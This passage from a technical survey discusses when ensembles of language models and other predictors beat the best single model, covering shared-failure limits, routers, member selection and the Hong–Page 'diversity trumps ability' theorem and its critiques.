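### Hard questions and tempting answers

Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different. The questions themselves could also produce much of the same pattern. Random choice is a low baseline because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so two test-takers who don't know the answer will often pick the same one.

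Tempting wrong options could also explain why accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. A test might have plain questions, where a model that errs picks one of three wrong options at random, and trick questions, where every model that errs picks the same one. If half the questions that two weak models both miss are plain and half are trick, the models give the same wrong answer on two thirds of them. Two strong models that miss only trick questions give the same wrong answer on all the questions they both miss, even though the models themselves are no more alike. A mistake in the answer key has the same effect, because good models lose marks for giving the same correct answer.

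Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove the effect of question difficulty. Across 27,842 questions, the median agreement between pairs of models was 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Zinner then estimated how difficult each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, used these estimates to predict each model's results, and measured the correlation that remained between pairs. The median was −0.018, which is close to zero. The two figures measure slightly different things, so the second isn't simply the first with difficulty removed, but the result fits the view that models mostly fail together because some questions are hard.

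In a separate test of ten models, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different developers. When Zinner grouped models by their failures, the groups matched the developers barely better than random groups would have.

However, this kind of adjustment can't fully separate hard questions from shared weaknesses. It estimates a question's difficulty from how the models did on it, so if every model had the same gap in its training data, the affected questions would look hard. The distinction matters when choosing a partner, because a model with different training might fill a gap in the data but won't necessarily do better on a question that is hard for all models.

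### One minus the shared-failure rate

Whatever causes them, the questions that every member gets wrong limit what an ensemble can achieve. The fraction of such questions is the shared-failure rate, F. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the limit for any combiner that returns one of its members' answers, which covers routers and votes. It also covers cascades, which ask a cheap model first and call a stronger one only when the cheap one seems unsure. The accuracy of such a combiner can't exceed

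1 − F

The limit holds because when every member's answer is wrong, any choice among them is wrong too. An oracle that picks a correct answer whenever there is one reaches the limit exactly. If the best member's accuracy is B, choosing among the answers can therefore improve on it by at most 1 − F − B, the share of questions that the best member misses and some other member gets right.

The limit is older than language models, as Chen acknowledges. It doesn't apply to averages or aggregators, which can produce a right answer that no member gave. With repeated sampling, a question belongs in F only if none of the sampled answers is right.

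The correlations between pairs of models don't determine F. In the previous section's two trios of 60% models, every pair has the same correlation, yet F is 0 in the first trio and 20% in the second, so the limits are 100% and 80%. Chen proves the point with three models whose errors are uncorrelated in every pair, where F can still be either 0 or 25%. A high limit may also be of little use in practice. In the first trio, at least one member always answers correctly, but on 60% of the questions only one does, and a majority vote rejects its answer.

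One can estimate F directly from a set of graded questions. Chen tested fifteen models on 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks, and all fifteen failed on the same 16 (3.3%). The 95% confidence interval for F ran from 1.9% to 5.4%. Even if F is only 1.9%, the limit is 98.1%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3%, so if that score is accurate, no router or vote among the fifteen could add more than about 5.8 points. If a gain of 5.8 points wouldn't justify an ensemble's cost, there is no reason to build it. The check can only rule ensembles out, because a real combiner may not achieve the possible gain, even when it is large.

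### Mathematics, code and science

Chen then applied the same measurement to a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading commercial models of mid-2026 to small open ones. The tests used competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, programming problems from competitions on the website Codeforces, and multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. Only the mathematics results cover the full pool.

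| | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Questions that every model missed | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Shared-failure rate | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Limit | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, which is far more shared failures than their pairwise correlations would suggest. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often pairs of models fail together. It predicted a shared-failure rate of 2.1%, and the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. For code, the observed rate was 3.1 times the prediction.

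The discrepancy grew with the size of the pool, from none for pairs to 2.5 times for all 67 models. Chen explains it by supposing that a share π of the questions defeat every model, while on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. The shared-failure rate for m models is then

F = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

If π is 5% and a is 20%, F is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.03% for five. F then stays just above 5% however many more models are added. Under a Gaussian copula, the predicted F instead keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows.

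These rates depend on few questions, and the 95% interval for mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key or the grading program would also look like a question that every model missed. For code, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems where the grader accepted a known correct solution. The pool left out separate "thinking" versions of models, which reason at length before answering, so the best mathematics score is low for 2026. However, the result was similar on harder competition problems, where all 67 models failed on 13 of 298.

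### Changing only the answer format

The multiple-choice format may explain why science seems to offer the most to gain from combining models. To check, Chen removed the options from the GPQA questions and had 18 models write their own answers. Five language models judged by majority vote whether each answer matched the correct one, and none judged its own answers. On the 79 questions for which all 18 models had a graded answer, the shared-failure rate was 12.7% (10 questions). In multiple-choice form, at least one model had answered each of those questions correctly.

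Every model fails on 19 questions if all the judges must accept an answer for it to count as right, and on 3 if one judge's approval is enough. The rate of shared failure would probably have been higher with all 130 questions, since the ones dropped for lack of complete answers were harder. For the 11 models that took part in both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the best model's from 91% to 77%.

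Guessing explains a good part of the difference. If 18 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is only about 0.6%, and with the 52 models of the original test it is practically zero. A large enough pool will therefore almost always contain a right answer, even to a question that none of the models can solve. The oracle counts these lucky guesses as correct, but a real router cannot identify them, so the 15.4 points of possible gain in science overestimate what better routing could achieve. The same applies to any multiple-choice test scored by how often at least one model was right.

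### How much the routers captured

Chen tested four routers with the pool of fifteen models on the four easier benchmarks, where the oracle was 4.4 points more accurate than the best model.

- The simplest router used the words in a question and its subject to predict which model would do best. It scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best model, and so captured 9% of the possible gain. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 67% to a gain of 50%.
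- A more complex router predicted each model's chance of being right, and lost 9%.
- Another picked a model directly and lost about 1.3 times as much accuracy as a perfect router would have gained.
- The last was a language model, GPT-5-mini, which read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths. It chose the best model every time and so gained nothing.

Chen concludes that a question's text contains little information about which model will be right when the leading models disagree, but the test was too small to establish this. The possible gain of 4.4 points on 480 questions amounts to about 21 questions that the best model got wrong and another model got right, and these have to be split between training the router and testing it. Chen didn't train routers on the harder mathematics, code or science questions, where the possible gains were larger.

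Routing has worked better elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Avengers-Pro, which groups similar questions and sends each group to the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost on it. They reported state-of-the-art results using eight leading models on six difficult benchmarks. Such a router can work if some models are better at certain types of question and it can recognise those types, without having to predict individual mistakes.

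### Why a market might leave little to gain

*The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Roth, 2026) proposes that, at any given time, simple ensembles should do little better than the best single model available for the same cost per question. If combining cheap models reliably beat an expensive one, someone could make money by selling the combination. In finance, the efficient market hypothesis implies that easy opportunities for arbitrage, which means profiting from a mismatch between prices, don't last. Roth then works out what the AI version would mean for three kinds of ensemble.

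If three models each cost one cent per question, are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The vote would be a bargain if the best single model for three cents were right only 82% of the time. If there are no such bargains, either the three-cent model must be right close to 90% of the time or the one-cent models must make many of the same mistakes. Roth proves more generally that, without such bargains, the errors of models that a buyer could afford together must be concentrated on a small fraction of questions, including a large "hard core" that is difficult for all of them.

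For routing, the hypothesis implies that no specialist has a large advantage on a common, easily recognised type of question. If a cheap model were much better at tax questions, for example, a router could send those to it and the rest to a general model.

The third kind runs several models and uses a reliable checker to select a correct answer. A perfect checker would reach the limit of 1 − F, so the gain over the best affordable model would be 1 − F − B. This gain is small only if F is almost as large as 1 − B, the best model's error rate, which means that all the other models also miss nearly every question the best model misses.

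This doesn't require the models to share training data or architecture, so it offers another explanation for why models from unrelated developers fail together. But Roth assumes that the bargains are absent and derives what follows. Whether competition removes them depends on whether buyers or resellers notice the opportunity and find it worth the trouble. They would need graded questions to choose members and weights and, for the third kind of ensemble, a reliable checker, which many tasks don't have.

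The hypothesis also concerns ensembles with the same budget as the single model. Chen's 15.4 points in science don't contradict it, because getting them would require answers from up to 52 models and a perfect choice among them.

To test the theory, Roth examined quarterly snapshots of commercial language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Combining models brought only small gains at equal cost. Errors were strongly concentrated in a large set of questions that were hard for all the models, and few models had a marked speciality. This fits the hypothesis, but the theorems imply that small gains and shared errors go together, so finding both doesn't show that competition caused either. Similar training or difficult questions could have produced the same pattern. MMLU also favours the hypothesis, because the leading models already answer most of it correctly,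 leaving little to gain.

In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Trask takes the opposite position, predicting that the most capable system will from now on always be a routed or weighted ensemble of weaker models. Trask cites one ensemble that beat the best models at half the price. Another, which Trask built, scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test. A few successes like these are compatible with Roth's hypothesis, which allows for small or short-lived gains. Large gains that persisted at equal cost would contradict it.

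A test on medical questions came closer to Roth's prediction. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3%. The best possible committee, chosen after the results were known, reached only 89.4%. It had four members, so it needed four answers to every question to gain 1.1 points over the best single model. A committee drawn only from the larger models did equally well.

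## Choosing members: why the most accurate models can make a worse ensemble

Choosing the k most accurate candidates is the obvious way to build an ensemble of k models, but it can fail when those models make nearly the same errors, as the two most accurate of models A, B and C did in the section on averaging. Under some conditions this top-k rule cannot fail, and those conditions help to explain why it fails elsewhere.

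### When the top-k rule is right

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for yes-or-no questions, no choice of k models has a lower error rate than the k most accurate ones if certain conditions hold. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, that each model is wrong equally often whichever answer is correct, that every model does better than a coin toss, and that the combiner makes the best possible use of the answers.

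The proof treats a worse model as a better one with noise added. Suppose three models err 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Flipping a random third of the 20% model's answers imitates the 40% model. The imitation errs 40% of the time, because it is wrong when the 20% model errs and its answer is kept (20% × 2/3 = 13.3%) or when the 20% model is right and its answer is flipped (80% × 1/3 = 26.7%). A combiner with the 10% and 20% models can therefore do anything it could do with the 10% and 40% models by adding the noise first.

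### How much a new member adds

When models' errors are not independent, a candidate's value depends on which members the ensemble already has. Turkmen and colleagues measure this value in bits. If yes and no are equally common, the uncertainty about the right answer is one bit before any model answers. A perfect model removes all of it, a coin toss removes none, and a model that errs 20% of the time removes 0.28 bits. A candidate's new information is the amount of uncertainty its answer removes once the current members' answers are known.

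If the models' errors don't depend on which answer is correct, the new information equals

information from the candidate alone − overlap between its answers and the members' + dependence between its errors and the members'

Here overlap and dependence are also in bits, and measure how much you can learn about one set of answers or errors from the other. The table applies the formula to a one-member ensemble and one candidate, each wrong 20% of the time.

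| Questions both get wrong | Candidate alone | Overlap of answers | Dependence of errors | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 4% (independent errors) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The dependence term is positive whether the models' errors coincide more or less often than they would by chance, because either pattern is informative. In the bottom row, though, the larger overlap subtracts more than the dependence term adds. In other cases, the dependence term can outweigh the overlap. Kontoyiannis and Lucena, in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, show that two correlated noisy readings of a signal often provide more information about it than two independent ones.

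These rows can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. With only two models, even the best combiner errs 20% of the time in all three rows, because it can only guess when the models disagree. Adding a third model that also errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, lowers the ensemble's error rate to 8% in the top row, 10.4% in the middle row and 14% in the bottom row.

### Greedy selection against the top-k rule

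Twelve candidates can form 792 different ensembles of five. Turkmen and colleagues avoid checking them all by adding one model at a time:

1. Collect every candidate's answers to a set of labelled questions.
2. Choose the model whose answers give the most information about the labels.
3. Estimate how much new information each remaining model would add to the current members, and add the model with the most.
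4. Repeat step 3 until the ensemble has k members.

Choosing five models from twelve takes only 50 estimates. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best next step and never changes earlier choices, so it can miss the best ensemble. The combiner is a lookup table that matches each pattern of the members' yes and no answers to the label that was more common for that pattern in the labelled data.

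Turkmen and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and positive or negative film reviews (IMDB). They turned each exam question into two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the right answer and one proposing a wrong answer. They used 80% of the data to choose members and fill the lookup table, and the rest for testing. The results table shows error rates averaged over 30 runs.

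| Members | MedMCQA: top-k | MedMCQA: greedy | MMLU: top-k | MMLU: greedy | IMDB: top-k | IMDB: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 3.54% | 3.51% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 3.39% | 3.58% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 14.2% | 3.77% | 3.35% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 3.87% | 3.27% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 18.1% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 4.03% | 3.82% |
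| All 12 or 13 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 4.13% | 4.13% |

The greedy method did better with five or six members on all three datasets, but by less than one percentage point. It did worse with three members on IMDB. On the medical questions, the top-k ensembles barely improved on the best single model at any size.

Four of the five most accurate models on the medical questions were from OpenAI. In the run whose choices Turkmen and colleagues list, the greedy method kept only the best two of these, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and added Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The five models it chose averaged 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the top five, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked seventh of the twelve models.

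Selecting too strongly for diversity gave worse results than ignoring it. Turkmen and colleagues also tried a version that penalised overlapping answers but left out the dependence term. The second model it selected was the least accurate in the pool, at 66.0%, and the third was the next least accurate. A majority vote among these three was wrong 23.1% of the time. With the lookup table, which can learn to ignore weak members, the error was 17.1%, no better than the best model alone.

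Some of the greedy method's advantage comes from the lookup table rather than from better members. On MMLU, the top six models had an error of 14.9% with the table but 14.5% with a plain majority vote, which halves their gap with the greedy method. On IMDB, a weighted vote lowered the top six's error from 3.87% to 3.52%. The medical result is stronger evidence that the choice of members matters, because neither kind of vote got the top-k error below 17.0%.

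An ensemble of every model did worse than the best model alone on all three datasets. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of answers, and the medical data had only about 6,700 labelled examples to fill the table, so many patterns were rare or missing. But this explains only part of the loss, since a weighted vote of all twelve was still wrong 18.2% of the time.

Adding models also has a theoretical limit. Turkmen and colleagues describe the dependence between errors with a Gaussian copula, the statistical model from the previous section. If every model is 80% accurate and the copula's correlation is 0.55, the average in their medical pool, the error rate can't fall below about 12.8% however many models vote. Choosing members whose errors are less alike can lower this limit, which would be 9.2% at a correlation of 0.4.

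### When the two worst tests make the best pair

The top-k rule can fail even when errors are independent, if a model errs more often on one answer than on the other. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) starts from two earlier examples. In Elashoff's, the best and worst of three tests made a better pair than the best two. Toussaint found three yes-or-no tests for which the ranking of pairs was completely reversed, with the two worst tests making the best pair.

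Cover needed only two tests, whose results were independent given the true answer. Running the less accurate test twice gave the fewest errors, running each test once gave more, and running the more accurate test twice gave the most.

The same ordering appears in a simple example. Suppose the right answer is yes in half of all cases. Test E1 is wrong 20% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. Test E2 is always right when the answer is no, but it misses 45% of the cases where the answer is yes, so its overall error rate is 22.5%.

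| Tests used | Error when the answer is no | Error when the answer is yes | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 twice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| E1 and E2 | 20% | 9% | 14.5% |
| E2 twice | 0% | 20.25% | 10.1% |

Two runs of E1 are no better than one, because the combiner can only guess when they disagree. For the other two pairs, the best rule is to answer yes if either result is yes. With E1 and E2, this rule misses a yes only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.45 = 9% of the time. With two runs of E2, the rule misses a yes 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time but never gives a false yes.

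When E2 answers yes, it is always right, whereas E1 can be wrong whichever answer it gives. Their accuracies don't show this difference, because accuracy counts a wrong yes and a wrong no equally. The combining rule also has to use the difference. If it picked an answer at random whenever two runs of E2 disagreed, it would still be wrong 22.5% of the time. An earlier section found that two single votes can't beat the stronger model, but that result applies to votes that treat both answers alike.

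Adding a third test, M, reproduces Toussaint's reversal. M gives a false yes in 5% of cases where the answer is no and a false no in 38% of cases where it is yes, for an overall error of 21.5%. The two tests that are most accurate individually, E1 and M, err 15.8% of the time when combined, compared with 14.5% for E1 and E2 and 11.05% for the two least accurate, M and E2.

Ranking the tests by information avoids the mistake. E2 gives 0.35 bits, M gives 0.30 and E1 gives 0.28, the reverse of their order by accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues' greedy method would choose E2 first and then M, which is the best pair of different tests. (In practice, they calculate new information directly from the data, without assuming that errors are equally likely for both answers.)

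The advantage of running E2 twice depends on the second run being independent of the first. That may be realistic for a laboratory test with random measurement errors, but a trained model tends to miss the same cases each time.

### Averages that hide specialists

A model with lower overall accuracy can also be the best at one subject. Suppose a test is half law and half medicine. One model scores 80% on both halves and another scores 78% on both. A third scores 95% on law but 45% on medicine, for an average of 70%. The top-k rule picks the first two, and a router that sends each subject to the better of them scores 80%. Pairing the first model with the third would raise the router's score to 87.5%.

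Finding such a specialist requires measuring accuracy separately for each subject, because a model's description may not match its actual strengths. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained for physics and chemistry. Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, built from the same base model, did as well or better in every scientific field, and its advantage was especially clear in physics and chemistry. The questions that only a specialist answered correctly were spread fairly evenly across the fields.

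Some models do have a measurable speciality. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets arranged in rows and columns (tabular data). One of the models, TabPFNv2, can handle only small datasets, but it beat the others by a large margin on the 33 within its limits. Erickson and colleagues warn that a leaderboard with one score per model wrongly suggests that the lower-ranked models are unnecessary.

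### Noise in the ranking

Even a ranking for the right task depends partly on luck. The standard error of a model's measured accuracy on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is its true accuracy. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, this is about 1.8 percentage points, so the score can easily be off by three points.

Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But if exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of 2 points. A model that is truly 2 points better will then score lower about one time in six.

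Choosing the highest score among many models makes the problem worse. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the top scorer on 500 questions will get about 83% on average, but it will average 80% on new questions. So when several candidates have nearly the same score, their ranking is a weak reason to choose one over another, and a clear difference in how their errors overlap with the other members' errors is a better one.

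Erickson and colleagues reduce this noise by training and testing each model on 9 to 30 different splits of every dataset. They also show that rankings depend on how people use the models. The top three models on their leaderboard each combined several versions of the same model with different settings. Without this step, all three would have ranked below the model in fourth place.

### Choosing members by trying them

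One can choose members by trying models together and measuring the result, rather than by predicting which will work well together. *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to do this with thousands of candidates. The procedure usually starts with the model that does best on held-out data. It then tries adding each candidate to the ensemble and keeps the one that most improves the ensemble's score, repeating this until no addition helps. The score can be accuracy or any other measure that matters for the task.

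If the procedure can pick the same model more than once, it can give that model more weight. With the earlier models A, B and C, if B's errors were as weakly correlated with C's as A's are, the procedure would pick A, then C, then A again, and stop. C would get a third of the weight, very close to its best weight of 0.34.

Stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992, replaces the fixed average or vote with a second model that learns from examples how to combine the members' predictions into a final one. It might learn to give more weight to one member on small numbers and to another on large ones. The examples must contain predictions for data that the members haven't trained on. Otherwise, a member that has memorised its training data will look perfect and get far too much weight.

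Cross-validation is the usual way to get such predictions without setting aside much data. Eight-fold cross-validation splits the training data into eight parts, trains each member on seven and records its predictions for the eighth. After eight rounds, each holding out a different part, every example has a prediction from a version of each member that wasn't trained on it. The second model then trains on these predictions.

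Both methods can still overfit. Greedy selection compares so many combinations that some will do well on the held-out data by luck. As the library grows, the score on the data used for selection keeps rising, while the score on new data may peak and then fall. Stacking overfits when the second model is too flexible for the number of examples, as Turkmen and colleagues' lookup table was with twelve members. Both methods use the held-out data to train the ensemble, so a fair test of its accuracy needs another set of examples.

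*Ensemble selection*, which covers a version of the greedy procedure for the machine-learning software WEKA, describes three safeguards. First, the procedure can pick the same model more than once, so it can give a good model more weight instead of adding a worse one. Second, it starts with a group of the best models instead of a single one, which makes it less likely that a model is chosen early by luck. Third, it runs the selection several times on random parts of the library and averages the resulting ensembles.

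On 15 small datasets, this version beat the best single model in all but a few cases. Limited resources allowed only one run per dataset, so the results don't show how much of the improvement was luck.

### Ensembles across model types

TabArena is a larger test, with models that include decision trees, neural networks, networks pretrained on other tables, and simple baselines such as linear regression. Erickson and colleagues simulated a weighted ensemble of all of them, and it beat every individual model. It also beat AutoGluon, a widely used system that trains and combines models automatically. The individual models were hard to beat because most were already ensembles of differently tuned versions of the same model.

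Researchers have long argued about whether decision trees or neural networks are better for tabular data. Erickson and colleagues call this a false choice, because both contribute to an ensemble that clearly beats either type alone. They think finding models that work well in ensembles is more important than finding models that beat the current leader.

The highest-ranked models didn't always get the largest weights in this ensemble. Erickson and colleagues suspect overfitting. The procedure that set the weights probably favoured models that did better on the data used for choosing than on the test data, so the weights may not show that some lower-ranked models complemented the rest especially well. The result is good evidence for combining different types of model, but it doesn't show how much the low-ranked ones added, because Erickson and colleagues didn't compare the full ensemble with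 one made only from the top few models.

### Pools of language models

Marjanović and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing members from 23 open language models, including by accuracy, size or diversity, and by asking GPT-5 to pick. They ran pools of up to 20 models on three difficult science tests and collected five answers per question from each model. They combined the answers with a router, a majority vote or a language model that judged which answer was best.

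Larger pools nearly always did worse relative to their best member, even though adding models kept raising the chance that at least one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest test, only pools from a single model family beat their best member. When a language model judged the answers, pools chosen for accuracy gained about two points on one of the other two tests and less than one point on the other.

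Choosing models for diversity worked badly when the ensemble decided by voting. Like the measures discussed earlier, the one that Marjanović and colleagues used favours inaccurate models. It is the number of questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly, divided by the number that at least one answered correctly. Two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors score 33%. An 80% model and a 10% model score at least 87.5%, even if the weaker one is never right where the stronger one is wrong. The first three models chosen this way were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate in the study, and two small models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The two small models together had twice as many votes as DeepSeek.

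The same measure worked better for routers, which can use a weak model only where it does well. A pool of 15 models chosen this way slightly outperformed its best member on one test.

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that choosing models from the same family gives the best results relative to a single model. But they compared each pool with its own best member, which is easier to beat in a family without a very strong model, so this is weaker evidence for choosing similar members than it seems. The same problem affects their finding that random pools often did better than carefully chosen ones, because many of the random pools left out DeepSeek, while every pool chosen for accuracy included it.

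The votes also depended on software that grouped answers with similar meanings. When Marjanović and colleagues made the grouping less strict on one of the tests, some pools chosen for accuracy or for making different errors had small gains. Part of the loss may have come from splitting the vote between different wordings of the same answer.

Weighting the votes can limit the harm from weak members. Rozza and colleagues tested their label-free weights on every group of three, five and seven models from their pool of nine. Their weights beat equal weights in 79% of the groups of three, 98% of the groups of five and all the groups of seven. The average improvement was 2.1 points for groups of three and nearly 5 points for the larger groups.

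But small groups give the method little agreement for judging reliability. When Rozza and colleagues changed one setting so that each model's answers counted as weaker evidence, the method failed in 58 of the 84 groups of three. Accuracy in those groups averaged 15.8%, far below random guessing. Anyone using such weights with a few models should check them against at least some labelled questions.

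## The theorem that diversity trumps ability

Some groups solve a problem by taking turns, with each member trying to improve on the best solution so far. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, proved that, under certain conditions, such a group does better with members picked at random than with the individually best solvers. This result, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability", goes further than showing that the top-k rule can fail. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, who all score between 60% and 90%, and must choose between hiring 20 of the top scorers and hiring 20 applicants picked at random.

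Solvers who take turns can build on each other's work, because one of them may reach a solution that another could not have found but can improve. This argument doesn't depend on errors cancelling out, which is how averaging helps. People easily confuse the theorem with the ambiguity decomposition, which Page also popularised, as a "diversity prediction theorem".

### The premises and the proof

Every possible solution has a value, and exactly one solution has the highest. A solver starts from some solution, searches in its own fixed way and stops when it can't find anything better. Its score is the average value of the solutions where it stops, over all possible starting points. The theorem has five premises:

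1. A solver never makes a solution worse, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
2. Every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution.
3. From any solution short of the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
4. One solver has a higher score than all the others.
5. There are unlimited copies of each solver, and both the group and the pool of candidates can be as large as necessary.

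In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) gives a small example that meets the first four premises. It has three solvers, called P, Q and R here, and four solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 after rescaling.

| Starting value | P stops at | Q stops at | R stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
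| Score | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

P is the best single solver, but it gets stuck at 50. Q can move from 50 to 75, and P can then move from 75 to 100, so P and Q together always find the best solution. R scores the same as Q on its own but adds nothing to P, because it gets stuck wherever P does. The two weaker solvers, Q and R, score 81.25 together, which is higher than P's score alone.

In a 2014 critique, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose each face stands for a different solver, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws pick the random group, which has a better than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers. A group with all six always reaches the best solution, because some solver can improve on any lesser one (premise 3) and none ever makes a solution worse (premise 1).

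The "best" group is the fifty highest-scoring solvers from 10,000 throws of the die. Number 1 will almost certainly come up far more than fifty times, so all fifty will be copies of number 1. Fifty copies do no better than one (premise 1), and one sometimes gets stuck (premise 2), so the random group does better.

Premise 1 also rules out the main danger of adding a weaker member to a vote, which is that it may help overturn a right answer. In Hong and Page's model, a weaker solver may fail to improve the current solution, but it can't make that solution worse.

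### Ten random solvers against the ten best

Hong and Page found the effect in computer simulations and offered the theorem to explain it. In the simulations, the solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different numbers from 1 to 12, in a fixed order, which allows 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 different solvers.

A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 first checks the point 1 ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with the point 4 ahead of its current position, then 11, then 1 again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and they take turns until none of them can find a higher value.

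The table shows averages over 50 trials. Diversity is the share of positions in which two solvers' numbers differ, averaged over all pairs in the group.

| | Best solvers' result | Random solvers' result | Best solvers' diversity | Random solvers' diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, numbers up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 solvers, numbers up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
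| 10 solvers, numbers up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random group's advantage shrank when the groups had 20 members, since a larger group of top solvers has to include more variety.

These solvers differed very little in ability. In a run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones 85.6, so the random group had only 1.5 points to make up. Working together raised the best group's score by 6.1 points and the random group's by 9.1. The simulation is therefore good evidence for choosing a slightly weaker solver that searches differently, but it doesn't test what happens with much weaker ones.

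### Thompson's objections

Thompson's main objection is that the theorem does little more than restate its premises. The random group contains every solver, while the "best" group contains only copies of a single solver. The premises guarantee that this solver sometimes fails and that all the solvers together never do.

Hong and Page had acknowledged part of Thompson's objection. They wrote that the best group consists of identical solvers only because they proved a simplified version of the theorem, with a finite number of solutions. They said the best solvers in the general version, which they left to a working paper, are similar but not necessarily identical. The objection still applies to the theorem they published.

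The conclusion does not follow without copies. If the two solvers chosen from Romaniega's example had to be different, P and Q would be one of the two highest-scoring pairs, and no group can beat P and Q. Premise 4 is also necessary. Romaniega constructs a case in which two different solvers tie for the highest score and always find the best solution together. A group of the best would include both, so a random group could at most equal it.

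Thompson also found a mistake in Hong and Page's formal version of premise 3, which requires only that some solver moves to a different solution, not necessarily a better one. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving, and Thompson gives an example in which all the solvers together do no better than the best one alone. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

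As Thompson points out, the theorem doesn't apply to the simulation either, so the simulation's results have to be judged separately. A solver at the second-highest point on the circle can improve only by reaching the highest one. Solvers' numbers go up to 20, so this is possible only if the highest point is at most 20 places ahead, which has a probability of about 1%. Otherwise every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point, which violates premise 3.

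Thompson's last objection is to the social claims. In a 2007 book, Page recommended that an employer choosing two hundred people from thousands of smart applicants look for difference and not just pick the top scorers. Thompson replies that the theorem has no bearing on this, because employers can't copy applicants. People also divide up work, which Hong and Page's solvers can't do. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people would probably paint different walls.

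### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. To test this, Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, blame the measure of diversity. It compares numbers position by position, so it treats solvers with 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they look the same distances ahead. A group gets stuck only where none of its members' numbers leads to a higher point, so a group with more distinct numbers has more ways to continue.

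In Thompson's own lists for numbers up to 20, the ten best solvers have only 10 different numbers among them, while a sample random group has 19. On Hong and Page's measure, the two groups score much closer together, at 89% and 97% of the maximum. When Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many numbers as possible, without choosing them at random, these groups clearly beat the random ones. This is strong evidence against Thompson's explanation. Singer had made a similar argument in another 2019 paper.

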